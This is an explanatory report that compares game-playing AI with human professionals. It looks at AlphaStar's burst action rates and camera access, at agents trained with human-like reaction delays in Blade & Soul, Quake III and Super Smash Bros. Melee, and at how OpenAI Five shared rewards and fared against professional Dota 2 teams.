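DeepMind capped AlphaStar's speed at 600 actions a minute over any five seconds, 400 over any 15 seconds and 300 over any minute (Irpan, 2019). AlphaStar could therefore act slowly before a battle and then take 50 actions in five seconds of fighting.

Suppose two players each issue 180 commands in a minute that includes a five-second battle. One spreads them evenly over the minute and the other concentrates them in the battle. Each player has 20 Stalkers, units that can Blink (jump a short distance) out of the enemy's range. The enemy fires at one Stalker at a time and nearly kills one every quarter of a second, so all 20 need rescuing. Each rescue takes two commands, one to select the Stalker and one to tell it where to jump.

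| | Even player | Burst player |
|---|---|---|
| Commands in the whole minute | 180 | 180 |
| Commands in the battle | 15 | 50 |
| APM in the battle | 180 | 600 |
| APM in the other 55 seconds | 180 | 142 |
| Stalkers rescued | 7 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The even player loses 13 Stalkers, while the burst player loses none and has ten commands left for aiming. But the burst player gives up 35 commands in the quieter part of the minute, when many commands achieve little anyway.

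A real battle is messier, since the enemy's fire weakens as its units die. It is also much harder for a person, who would have to find each wounded Stalker in a moving crowd and click on it. AlphaStar gives orders by unit identifier and map coordinate instead of with a mouse, so it never clicks on the wrong unit.

### What the recordings contain

Korzekwa found this pattern in the recordings of MaNa's games. In the second game, MaNa's fastest five seconds reached 615 APM and AlphaStar's reached 495. MaNa's peak came early, when he was switching between his workers and his main building without giving either new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak during the fight that probably decided the game. It picked off the most vulnerable units, lifted others off the ground to disable them, and then attacked MaNa's workers.

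Over the five games against MaNa, Korzekwa counted 14 occasions when AlphaStar averaged more than 400 actions per minute for five seconds of combat, and six when it averaged more than 500. In the 15 matches between professionals that he studied, he couldn't confidently say that anyone had passed 400 to 450 in combat, once he discounted repeated clicks and orders for new units. One professional won with a combat peak of 215, while AlphaStar's lowest peak in a win over MaNa was just under 500.

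Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, although he thought this was harder to prove than many critics assumed. He is not an expert player, and he judged by eye which bursts counted as combat.

*Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, summarises Pietikäinen's claim that AlphaStar kept up more than 1,000 APM for five seconds at a time, while the fastest person can't sustain more than 500 for longer than a second or two. The AlphaStar figure is much higher than Korzekwa's, probably because the tools count actions differently. DeepMind explained in its October post that when the program selects units, an ability and a target in one action, the game's counter may register up to three. AlphaStar could therefore obey DeepMind's limit and still look far faster than any human, because 50 actions in five seconds could appear on screen as 1,800 APM.

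One participant in *Did AlphaStar just click faster* said that in most fights AlphaStar clicked about as often as its opponent, but its clicks were better. Bursts of faster clicking were rare, but a few seconds can decide a StarCraft match.

### Seeing the whole map

The first version of AlphaStar also had the advantage of receiving details of every visible unit at once, while TLO and MaNa had to move a camera. DeepMind argued that AlphaStar still divided its attention much as a person does, because it switched between areas about 30 times a minute, similar to both professionals. But AlphaStar could switch without moving a camera or losing sight of what was happening elsewhere. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, said that DeepMind had dropped the camera mainly to reduce computation, because a game with camera moves takes two to three times as many actions.

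Irpan describes how this helped against MaNa's Dark Templars, attackers that are invisible except for a faint shimmer. A busy player can easily miss it, especially off screen. AlphaStar started building Observers, which reveal invisible units, as soon as the Dark Templars came within its range. In the fourth game, it attacked MaNa's army with three groups of Stalkers at once, moving them in and out until they had destroyed all his Immortals. A person would have had to jump the camera between the groups.

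Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, distinguish input fairness (what each side can observe) from output fairness (how each side can act). The camera version of AlphaStar that MaNa beat in the live game was closer to a human player in both respects, but it still received a list of units instead of a picture and never misclicked.

We can't tell from that game how much the camera mattered, because the prototype also had only half the training of the agents that had beaten MaNa. Agents with that shorter training lost to the later ones 94% of the time. Korzekwa suspected that both the camera and the shorter training contributed to the loss, since the prototype seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map.

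### Tighter rules for the public ladder

Scientific American reported that DeepMind restricted AlphaStar's reflexes before its 2019 games on the public server, to make the contest fairer. Vinyals and colleagues worked out the new conditions with professional players and Blizzard employees. AlphaStar had to move a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, down from 50. This cap included camera moves but not repeated actions.

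The cap still allowed fast play. AlphaStar can select a Stalker and make it jump in a single action, so 22 actions would be enough to rescue all 20 Stalkers in the example above. The speeds AlphaStar actually reached are therefore more informative than the cap. The table gives effective APM as the game reported it, and the middle column shows the rate each player exceeded only 0.1% of the time.

| Race | Player | Average | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
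|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | AlphaStar | 183 | 487 | 571 |
| Terran | Humans | 174 | 671 | 873 |
| Protoss | AlphaStar | 187 | 503 | 587 |
| Protoss | Humans | 165 | 739 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | AlphaStar | 211 | 655 | 823 |
| Zerg | Humans | 205 | 1,259 | 4,166 |

Unlike in January, AlphaStar's average was slightly higher than its human opponents', and its peaks were much lower. But the human peaks are a poor guide to fighting speed. A human peak of 4,166 commands a minute is 69 a second, which is faster than anyone can click and almost certainly comes from holding down a key that repeats an order. The table therefore doesn't show that AlphaStar was slower than people in battle.

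Korzekwa's evidence on this point is more useful, though less thorough. He looked at games from the summer of 2019 in which players believed they had faced AlphaStar. The suspected AlphaStar accounts' fastest bursts were about 380 APM and happened outside combat. If those accounts were AlphaStar, it had lost most of the burst speed it used against MaNa.

AlphaStar's reaction delay had two parts. It took about 110 milliseconds to process an observation and act on it, and it set in advance when it would next observe the game, on average 370 milliseconds later. If that interval had always been exactly 370 milliseconds, AlphaStar would have responded to an unexpected event after 110 to 480 milliseconds, or 295 on average. In practice it sometimes waited several seconds, so it could react very late.

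The 350-millisecond delay that DeepMind reported in January combined about 250 milliseconds between looks at the game with about 100 for processing and communication. If the looks were evenly spaced, AlphaStar would have taken about 225 milliseconds on average to respond to a surprise, and about 100 at its fastest. A person needs roughly 250 milliseconds to respond to a simple signal, so AlphaStar's average was close to human speed, but its quickest responses were faster.

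Professionals found the new version much fairer. TLO said AlphaStar's control was excellent but not superhuman, and that with a limited camera it sometimes missed things when he attacked in several places. He had advised DeepMind and co-authored the paper, so his view isn't independent. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, another professional DeepMind consulted, compared AlphaStar's reflexes and speed to those of the best professionals, but thought its strategies were entirely its own. MaNa said the limits made for compelling games.

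AlphaStar still had some advantages over people. It could select any set of its units directly, while people rely on control groups, which are units they have assigned to a key. It could also aim at places outside its camera view more accurately than a person can. Vinyals and colleagues say that it didn't seem to exploit these abilities, because it had learned from human games. But players on the ladder noticed that the suspected AlphaStar accounts never used control groups, though strong players almost always do.

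### Testing the limits

DeepMind tested how much the action cap mattered by training agents under different caps, in the same simplified setup it used to test how much human games helped. The last column gives win rates, calculated from the rating gaps with the paper's formula.

| Cap relative to AlphaStar's | Actions per five seconds | Rating | Implied win rate against the agent with the normal cap |
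|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1,145 | 27% |
| 25% | 5.5 | 1,419 | 42% |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 | 50% |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 | – |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 | 42% |
| No cap | No limit | 1,392 | 41% |

Halving the cap on AlphaStar's actions made almost no difference to its strength. Even at a tenth of the cap, or 26 actions a minute, it was stronger than an agent that only imitated people, which had a rating of 936. An agent that slow can't win by saving Stalkers one at a time, so it must have been making better decisions.

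Loosening the cap made agents weaker, which surprised DeepMind. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents may have spent their training refining control in battle instead of learning varied strategies. In February 2019, Irpan had similarly suggested that tighter limits might force AlphaStar to learn stronger strategies if it was relying too heavily on its Stalker control.

Pietikäinen suspected that the bursts arose because AlphaStar had copied pointless repeated clicking from human games and couldn't unlearn it. On his account, a tight cap would have let the useless clicks crowd out useful ones, so DeepMind had to raise it, and AlphaStar then used the extra room for superhuman control. The later tests don't support the idea that DeepMind couldn't enforce a tight cap, but the new cap ignored repeated actions, which may be how DeepMind got around the problem.

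The tests are weak evidence about the January matches because the agents played other agents. A fast agent gains little from its speed against opponents that are also fast and exact, but it might gain a lot against a person. The 200% row is close to the January limit, but it doesn't follow that AlphaStar would have done better against MaNa at half the speed.

DeepMind also tested the camera, using networks that had only learned to imitate people. They won 96% of their games against the game's built-in "elite" opponent without the camera and 87% with it, so the camera roughly tripled their losses. The disadvantage may be larger against a person who deliberately attacks in several places, or smaller after the agent has practised with the camera in league training.

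### The evidence for strategy

AlphaStar's clearest strategic novelty was how many workers it built. Players usually stop before a base reaches its full mining capacity, because each extra worker brings in less. AlphaStar kept building them, even when this delayed its second base. Irpan thought this was reasonable, since spare workers reduce the damage from enemy raids. Building more workers takes no special dexterity, so a human player could copy it.

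AlphaStar's preference for Stalkers is harder to interpret. It kept making them even against Immortals, which normally beat them, and controlled its Stalkers well enough to win before the Immortals could take over. This strategy worked only because of AlphaStar's execution and would probably have been a bad one for MaNa.

Battles also involve judgement. Irpan was impressed by how well AlphaStar chose when to advance and when to retreat, a choice that depends on the position and makeup of both armies and on guesses about unseen enemies. TLO made the same point about the final version.

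Speed alone had not been enough for earlier StarCraft programs. According to Vinyals and colleagues, they issued tens of thousands of actions a minute or saw the whole map at once, but still couldn't beat professionals or even strong casual players. AlphaStar needed good plans to reach positions where its control of units could win.

The professionals gave mixed accounts of the first matches. TLO said AlphaStar had shown him strategies he hadn't thought of, and MaNa praised its variety and its human style. But in an online question session soon after the broadcast, MaNa said that there had been few crucial decisions and that AlphaStar had won because of its mechanics. Whenever the two armies were about the same size, AlphaStar won the fight. He thought its main weakness was that it tended not to move on to more advanced units.

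On the ladder, the suspected AlphaStar accounts made mistakes that skilled players rarely make. Korzekwa describes them trapping themselves in their own base with buildings, crowding units into dangerous bottlenecks and sticking with tactics that weren't working. They still won most of their games. The final version's strategy was therefore good but uneven, and its control was at least as good as a strong human's.

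MaNa's account and Korzekwa's measurements both suggest that unit control decided most of MaNa's games. Unit control doesn't explain the Grandmaster rating as well, because AlphaStar earned it with lower peak action rates and a camera view. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure*, still attribute AlphaStar's professional level partly to "inhumanly fast maneuvers".

### Which claims can the data settle?

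The recordings show that AlphaStar was slower than MaNa on average but faster in the fights that mattered, so DeepMind's average was accurate but did not support its conclusion. The ablation tests, in which DeepMind changed one feature at a time, also rule out the claim that AlphaStar's ability came from speed alone.

The matches don't show whether AlphaStar would have beaten MaNa at human speed. The January and ladder versions differed in their action caps, cameras, races, maps and length of training, so comparing their results doesn't isolate any one cause. Vinyals and colleagues report no rematch between MaNa and the final version. More generally, *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (Volz and Naujoks, 2020) argues that matches like these reveal little about an AI's particular strengths, and recommends tests that vary how much of one ability a game requires.

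Researchers could test how much AlphaStar owed to speed by training otherwise identical agents under several action caps and having each play the same professionals. They could separately add small aiming errors, since none of DeepMind's caps tested the value of never misclicking. A participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested running StarCraft at a tenth of its normal speed. He compared the usual game to blitz chess, where time pressure hurts people more than computers. If AlphaStar still won when professionals had time to control every unit, its decisions would be a likelier reason than its speed.

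Whether the January matches were fair is partly a question of values. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would require a machine that was essentially a human being. They also cite Haomiao Huang, who argued that AlphaStar was right to exploit its speed because DeepMind wanted methods for solving real problems, where a fast and precise machine is useful.

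## What happens when AI is slowed to human reaction times?

Canaan and colleagues base their claim that no match between a human and a machine can be completely fair on a list of seven ways in which the two sides can differ:

- Input: what each side can observe, such as a picture on a screen or an exact list of units.
- Output: how each side can act, including its speed, precision and reaction time.
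- Experience: how much each side has played the game.
- Knowledge: what each side has received from others, such as a book of openings.
- Compute: how much computing power each side has.
- Psychology: whether fear, stress or tiredness affects each side's play.
- Common sense: what each side knows from outside the game, for example that dragons are usually dangerous.

Contests between people usually have rules about input and output, such as weight classes, and treat other differences as part of a player's skill. People praise a player who calculates further ahead than an opponent, but a machine that does the same may seem unfair. Removing such differences is also hard. A Go program tries out continuations before each move, which a person is not allowed to do on a spare board. If the organisers kept giving the person more of the program's tools, the program would eventually choose the moves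 for both sides. If they took tools away from the program instead, they would have no obvious place to stop, because all its methods come down to following instructions.

This is a good argument against using a match to decide whether a machine has human-level intelligence. But a match can still answer a narrower question, such as whether a program can beat certain professionals when its commands take effect a quarter of a second late. If a program wins with slower reactions than its opponents, reaction speed can't explain the win, even if the match is unfair in other ways. The organisers need to state the limits they set and the differences that remain. Volz and Naujoks want researchers to describe the problem, the complexity of the program and how they collected the results. Canaan and colleagues also see value in unfair matches, partly because later research often makes the winning systems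 less reliant on extremely fast reactions.

### Adding the delay before or after training

Researchers can slow an agent by holding each of its commands in a queue before passing it to the game. They can add this delay after the agent is trained or train the agent with it from the start, and the results can be very different.

An attack in a fighting game might land 16 frames after it begins, or about 270 milliseconds at 60 frames a second. An agent trained without a delay may learn to step back three frames before the hit, so that the opponent misses and is left exposed. If researchers then add a 12-frame delay, the agent steps back nine frames after the hit. An agent trained with the delay can learn to send the command as soon as the attack begins, so that it steps back four frames before the hit. With the delay, neither agent can react in time to an attack that lands in ten frames, but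 the second can learn to keep its distance or to guess when the attack is coming.

Adding a delay after an agent is trained slows its reactions and also ruins the timing it learned at a faster speed. People build their habits around human reaction times. Training an agent with the delay lets it do the same, so this is the fairer test of whether a program can win at human speed. DeepMind did something similar when it trained a separate AlphaStar agent under each action cap.

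Adding a delay to an agent after training helps show how much it relies on speed, because its decision rule stays the same. Training the agent with the delay also changes how it makes decisions.

### Blade & Soul

*Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Rho and colleagues, 2019) describes agents for Blade & Soul, an online game by NCSOFT in which two players can fight a three-minute duel. Every tenth of a second, the agents chose one of 44 skills or did nothing. In matches against professionals, the team delayed the agents' decisions by 230 milliseconds on average, which they give as the average reaction time of the game's professionals. Both sides played the same type of character with the same skills.

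The team trained three agents with different rewards. The aggressive agent lost points for every moment a fight lasted and for staying far from its opponent. The defensive agent had neither penalty and received more reward for protecting its own health than for damaging its opponent. The balanced agent's rewards were in between. Each agent trained against past versions of itself and the other two.

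Two former world champions tested the agents first, playing as many games as they liked against each. Three other professionals then played them at the 2018 world championship. The last column of the table shows each agent's results in 1,000 games against a program trained by ordinary self-play.

| Agent | Test games | Championship | Total against professionals | Win rate against the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
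| Aggressive | 9–1 | 2–0 | 11–1 | 59.5% |
| Balanced | 4–5 | 1–2 | 5–7 | 63.8% |
| Defensive | 5–3 | 0–2 | 5–5 | 63.2% |

The aggressive agent did worst of the three against the program and by far the best against people. All three had the same delay against the professionals, so reaction time doesn't explain the difference. In interviews, the team learned that human players often need breaks between exchanges, and the aggressive agent never gave them any. Constant attack is a strategy, but it works so well partly because the agent doesn't tire, and a reaction delay doesn't remove that advantage.

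These results show that agents with roughly a professional's reaction time can compete with professionals, and in one style beat them, although ten or twelve games per agent is a small sample. Oh and colleagues report no games against these players without the delay, so the results don't show how much it weakened the agents. The paper says the matches used the delay but not whether the agents also trained with it. If they didn't, the results may understate how well such agents can play at human speed.

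### Quake III

DeepMind tried both methods on agents that played capture the flag in Quake III Arena, a first-person shooter. Each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base, and players can tag opponents to send them back to their starting point. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents that learned by playing with and against each other on randomly generated maps (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*). The agents saw the game as 15 small, coarse images a second.

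The agents won more often than 40 people with experience of first-person games, and no pair of people beat a pair of agents. The agents tagged opponents faster and more accurately at short range, but people were better at long range, probably because they saw a sharper picture.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from seeing an opponent to trying to tag them | 258 ms | 559 ms |
| Average time from seeing an opponent to tagging them | 233 ms | 627 ms |
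| Accuracy | 80% | 48% |
| Share of tags made at long range | 0.5% | 17% |

To measure how much the agents' speed and accuracy mattered, the team took trained agents and randomly discarded some of their tag commands in games against the bots that come with Quake. Cutting the agents' accuracy from 80% to 40%, slightly below the human level, lowered their win rate from 100% to 90%. Slowing their average successful tag to 375 milliseconds made no difference, but at 448 milliseconds, still faster than people, their win rate fell to 85%.

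Because the agents' decisions stayed the same, this test measures how much they gained from tagging well against these bots. Discarding commands is a rough imitation of slow reactions, since the agents still saw every opponent immediately. The bots also lost nearly every game, which could hide some of the value of speed. But Jaderberg and colleagues describe the results as a lower bound on what the agents could do, because the agents had no chance to adapt.

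The team later trained new agents with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) reports that strong human players won 21% of games against them, intermediate players won 12%, and testers who looked for weaknesses won 30%. The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as people did but captured, picked up and recovered flags more often, so their advantage probably came from where they went and how they worked together.

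The length of the delay also seems reasonable. If the full delay were added to the 258 milliseconds the first agents took to attempt a tag, the delayed agents would have taken about 525 milliseconds, close to the 559 that humans took.

The delay seemed to weaken the agents, because all-human pairs had won no games against the undelayed agents in the first tournament. It may have mattered less against determined opponents, since two professional game testers in the 2018 study won 25% of their games against undelayed agents, and drew 6%, after 12 hours of practice. These were separate tests, so the comparison is rough.

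The two testers also used planning to beat the undelayed agents consistently on one fixed map, despite the agents' faster reactions. They spent six hours studying the agents' preferred routes, mapped them, and coordinated their own runs to avoid them. The method failed when the map changed every game.

The Quake results are the best evidence in these experiments that an agent can keep most of its advantage at human reaction speed. The human players were not top professionals, though, so the results don't show that a delayed agent would beat the best players.

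### Super Smash Bros. Melee

Delay did much more damage in Super Smash Bros. Melee, a 2001 Nintendo fighting game in which players try to knock each other off a stage. Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee*, trained an agent by self-play that could respond within 33 milliseconds. At two tournaments, it played ten professionals ranked between 16th and 70th and took more lives than it lost against each of them, 65 to 36 in total. It played only one character on one stage, and one player found that crouching at the edge made it behave oddly and eventually fall off the other side.

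The same team found that agents with two or four frames of delay were still fairly strong, but performance dropped sharply at around six to ten frames. An average person's reaction time is about 15 frames.

*At Human Speed* (Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum, 2018) examines why a reaction delay makes a game harder for an AI agent. When a delayed agent chooses a command, several earlier ones are still waiting in the queue, and each will change the situation before the new one takes effect. There are too many combinations of position and queue for the agent to learn a separate response to each. With 54 possible actions and six commands waiting, each position has 54⁶ possible queues, or about 25 billion. A small error also matters, because the right action depends on which of more than 300 states a character is in, such as jumping, rolling or recovering from a hit.

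The team's solution was to have the agent predict the present. A second neural network, P, learned how the game changes after each command. If s₀ is the last position the agent has seen and a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on are the commands in the queue, the agent calculates

sᵢ₊₁ = P(sᵢ, aᵢ)

once for each waiting command. The final result is an estimate of the position in which its new command will take effect, and the agent chooses on that basis. Training compares each prediction with what actually happened. The team took the idea from human perception, which appears to place a moving object slightly ahead of where the eye last saw it.

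In games between delayed agents, one that predicted all the way through its queue did much better than one that predicted halfway or not at all. The team then tested agents with roughly human reaction times against Professor Pro, ranked first in the UK and 41st in the world.

| Agent | Delay | Training | Games won and lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without prediction | 12 frames (200 ms) | 7 days | 0–6 |
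| With prediction | 12 frames (200 ms) | 3 days | 3–5 |
| With prediction | 14 frames (233 ms) | 10 days | 2–5 |

The agents in the first two rows had the same delay, so comparing them isolates the value of prediction. The difference between them is weak evidence by itself, since one this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time, but it is consistent with the results of the games between agents.

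The two agents with prediction lost ten of 15 games to a player ranked 41st, while the undelayed agent from 2017 had come out ahead of one ranked 16th. Their training differed from the 2017 agent's, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that the earlier agent owed much of its success to its fast reactions. The delayed agents still had the advantage of being able to act on every second frame, or 1,800 times a minute. Firoiu and colleagues note that even top StarCraft professionals rarely exceed 400 actions a minute.

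Recent Melee programs are much stronger, but researchers still haven't separated skill from speed. *Faynt* (Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on about 840,000 recorded human matches and then improved them through reinforcement learning. The smaller of its two agents won 240 of 244 games against 14 other programs. Those programs wait 21 or 24 frames (350 or 400 milliseconds) before each action takes effect, which is slower than an average person. Faynt's agents have no added delay because the team wanted the strongest possible player, and the team says it has not isolated the effect of this difference.

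Faynt also won all 68 games against a version of Slippi-AI, an earlier Melee program, that had no delay either. Its lead therefore doesn't come only from faster reactions, but nobody knows how many of the 240 wins it would keep with a 21-frame delay. The team could find out by training Faynt with that delay and repeating the games.

### How delay changes the game

Delaying an agent's commands is different from making it decide less often, which can even improve its play. In *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026) let agents in the fighting game Street Fighter II choose how long to hold each action. In most cases, the agents did best when they held actions for a long time and so responded slowly. Oh and colleagues found something similar in Blade & Soul. Agents that could change direction every tenth of a second never learned to move purposefully, because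 such a short move barely affects the fight. Of the four settings they tried, holding each direction for one second worked best.

Delay, by contrast, changes which skills the game rewards. In *FootsiesGym*, McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) studied this using Footsies, a very simple fighting game without long combinations of attacks. With no delay, agents could respond to any attack they saw begin, and play became purely reactive. As the delay grew, more attacks landed before the agents could respond, so they had to predict what the opponent would do. At very long delays, play became almost random.

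A delay creates hidden information because the agent can't yet act on the opponent's latest move. The game becomes something like rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses. A human-like delay therefore tests strategy better than instant reactions do, as long as the delay is about the right length. The default delay in FootsiesGym is eight frames, but Firoiu and colleagues consider 12 frames the fastest plausible reaction for a person. Agents trained with the default can still react to some attacks that a person would have to predict.

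## How did AI beat professionals in team games?

DeepMind's Quake agents with delayed reactions probably owed their advantage to positioning and teamwork, but they played two against two and didn't face top professionals. In Dota 2 and Honor of Kings, the games most similar to League of Legends, teams of five must cooperate for a whole match. AI has beaten professional teams in restricted versions of both.

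OpenAI's first Dota 2 bot beat Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, one of the world's top players, in a one-on-one match in August 2017, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. OpenAI (2018) introduced its five-player successor, OpenAI Five, in June 2018.

### Five copies of one network

OpenAI Five consisted of five copies of the same neural network, each controlling one hero and keeping its own memory of the match. Berner and colleagues report that each copy received about 16,000 numbers from the game 7.5 times a second instead of a picture. The numbers included the position, health and attack damage of the units its team could see, the time until each spell was ready again, and the last known state of enemy heroes hidden by the fog. Teammates share vision in Dota, so all five copies received nearly the same numbers, plus an input identifying the hero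 to control.

The interface left out whatever the fog hid, but it still gave Five an advantage, because Five received all at once what a person has to find by moving the camera and clicking on units and menus. Berner and colleagues don't think this distorted their matches much, but they didn't test it. Early versions of AlphaStar did play worse when they had to use a camera.

Part of Five's strategy came from rules written by people. These rules determined which abilities it upgraded, which items it bought and which it carried, and how it moved the courier, a unit that brings items from the shop.

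The network learned the rest through self-play, starting from random play. It played 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against older ones, so that it wouldn't forget how to beat earlier strategies. OpenAI (2019) reports that it played about 45,000 years of Dota in ten months.

AlphaStar made almost no progress without human games, while OpenAI Five learned without them. The most likely reason for the difference is the reward. DeepMind rewarded its agents mainly for winning, while OpenAI also rewarded Five for gold, kills and destroyed buildings, which occur throughout a match. When Berner and colleagues rewarded an agent only for winning, it still learned to beat a hand-written bot but needed many more games.

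### Sharing the reward

Most rewards went to individual heroes. A hero gained 0.006 for each unit of gold it earned and lost 1 when it died. Heroes that learn only from their own rewards have no reason to die for a teammate. But if the whole team shares every reward, a hero that wanders uselessly is still rewarded for a teammate's kill, so it learns little about which of its actions helped.

OpenAI moved gradually from individual to shared rewards, using a weight it called team spirit, written τ. Each hero's reward was

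r = (1 − τ) × ρ + τ × m

where ρ is what the hero earned itself and m is the average of what the five heroes earned. Suppose one hero blocks an enemy's path and dies, for −1, which lets a teammate collect 300 gold, for +1.8. The other three earn nothing, so m is 0.8 / 5, or 0.16. With τ at 0.8, the hero that died receives 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.16 = −0.072.

| Team spirit τ | Hero that died | Hero that got the gold | Each of the others |
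|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.80 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.65 | 1.31 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | −0.07 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

In this example, the hero that makes the sacrifice benefits only when τ exceeds about 0.86. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. In short tests, agents with no team spirit (τ = 0) learned fastest at first, but agents with τ = 0.5 soon overtook them. OpenAI expected full sharing to work best later in training but didn't test this.

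The full reward calculation had two more steps. Training subtracted the other team's average reward, because one team's gain is the other's loss. It also shrank every reward except the one for winning as the match went on, so gold earned 20 minutes in counted 36% as much as gold earned at the start. Without this reduction, the agent would have learned mostly from the end of the game, when heroes are much more powerful.

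### Cooperating without speech

Human teams talk during a match, but the five networks in OpenAI's first version had no communication channel between them. The commentator and former professional Blitz still said it felt like "five selfless players that know a good general strategy".

Sharing one network probably explains much of this coordination. Suppose two heroes can heal a wounded teammate, but only one needs to. Two people who don't speak may both cast the spell, or each may leave it to the other. Two copies of a network can learn a rule, such as "the closer one heals", and apply it to nearly the same information, so they can coordinate without communicating. They have also practised together in every game.

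The final version did share a little information between the copies. Before each decision, it pooled part of what the five had processed, so one copy could use details that only a teammate had received, such as the terrain around that teammate or its last action. Berner and colleagues didn't test whether this sharing helped.

The researchers found signs that the copies shared a plan. They trained extra outputs to predict, from each copy's memory, whether its hero would soon help destroy a particular building. In several attacks on buildings, the outputs predicted that all five heroes would take part, and they did. In others, the outputs predicted that one or two heroes wouldn't, and the recording showed those heroes busy elsewhere on the map.

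### From defeat to the world champions

OpenAI Five never played the full game of Dota. In June 2018, both teams had to use the same five heroes, and OpenAI banned several basic parts of the game. By August, Five could play 18 heroes, and by April 2019 it played 17 of the game's 117. The rules still excluded four items and power-ups that let a player control several units at once: Illusion Rune, Helm of the Dominator, Manta Style and Necronomicon.

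The restrictions helped the program because it had practised with only a small pool of heroes, while professionals had divided their practice among many more. Human teams also couldn't answer its picks with any of the other 100 heroes.

Berner and colleagues list these games against strong teams. The lengths are in minutes.

| Date | Opponent | Five's record | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
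| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 | 22, 25 | 36 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | 17 | 49, 39 |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0–1 | – | 52 |
| 23 August 2018 | Team of Chinese stars | 0–1 | – | 46 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | 49, 48, 32 | – |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | 24, 25, 28, 26 | – |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | 17, 32, 28 | – |
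| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | 38, 21 | – |

Five won one of its five games against professional teams in August 2018 and all 12 games after that. In August it struggled in long games. Counting all its games that month, its three wins took 25 minutes or less and its five losses took more than 35. Berner and colleagues describe its early style as a gamble on big group fights, with no way to recover if the fights went badly.

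The last two August defeats came at The International, Dota's annual championship, where a third party chose the heroes for both teams. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says Five had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* explains that gold matters more than kills because it buys upgrades, and that both human teams seemed to notice the bots were missing this. The human teams also trapped bots in situations they couldn't escape. WIN.gg noted that the bots spent too long in the lair of Roshan, a powerful neutral monster like Baron Nashor, and put scouting devices called wards in odd places.

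A rule change six days earlier may also have hurt Five's play. Until then each hero had its own invulnerable courier, which kept bringing healing items, so Five could attack without pause. At The International each team had one courier, which enemies could kill. OpenAI didn't blame the change for the defeats and said Five needed more training.

The version of Five that played in April 2019 had used eight times as much computing power as the August version and won 99.9% of its games against it, though OpenAI ran that test under the newer game rules, which favoured the newer version. In San Francisco, it beat OG, the winners of The International 2018. The Register (2019) reports that the bots got their first kill within ten seconds. OG killed three of Five's heroes in quick succession around the fifth minute, but lost three of its own around the 18th and never recovered. The second game took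 21 minutes. Li and colleagues wrongly place this win at The International 2018, where Five lost both its games.

Irpan (2019) pointed out that OG was no longer the consensus best team and stood 11th in one ranking at the time. He didn't think this mattered much, because Five had beaten three other professional teams.

OG also never pushed Five into the kind of long game it had lost the year before. Gwern, a writer on AI, asked whether OpenAI had repaired Five's long-term strategy or had only made its early game too strong for anyone to find out. Five's 48- and 49-minute wins over Team Lithium suggest at least some repair, although Berner and colleagues don't say whether Five was ever behind in those games.

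### Opening the program to the public

From 18 to 21 April 2019, anyone could play against OpenAI Five online in an event called Arena. Five played 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. People abandoned 3,140 of those games, often as soon as they saw an unfavourable choice of heroes, and OpenAI counted these as wins. Excluding abandoned games, Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

It took 459 games for anyone to beat OpenAI Five. ONE Esports reports that the first winner was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, in a 45-minute game. Altogether, 29 teams won 42 games. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten of them, while three others won three in a row. A team with an average chance of winning would need more than 1,700 games to win ten, so the best team must have been much stronger than average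 or have found a method that worked repeatedly. GamesBeat reports that teams that beat Five at least once won 24% of their games against it, which suggests the same about the winners as a group.

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said players had catalogued every weakness they could find but nobody had found an easy exploit. KataGo, by contrast, lost nearly every game to a novice-level attacker. But that attacker could consult a copy of KataGo's network and train against it for as long as necessary, while Arena's players had four days and could learn only by playing. OG's captain, N0tail, thought his team would win at least one of five more games, and would win "very very reliably" if it could play 50. Irpan reports seeing flaws in how the bots handled vision, the parts of the map each side can see.

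### Reactions, fights and the draft

OpenAI Five reacted to events in 217 milliseconds on average. It observed every fourth frame and acted on each observation four frames later, so it responded to an unexpected event after five to eight frames, or 167 to 267 milliseconds. The average is slightly faster than a person's response to even a simple signal, and it didn't change with the state of the game.

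The June 2018 version had reacted much faster, in 80 milliseconds. OpenAI raised the delay to 200 milliseconds that July and said it saw no change in how the bots played, because their strength came more from teamwork than from reflexes. It gave no measurements, and the same update added Roshan, wards and 13 more heroes, so this wasn't a test of the delay alone. Berner and colleagues tested how several other settings affected training, but not the delay.

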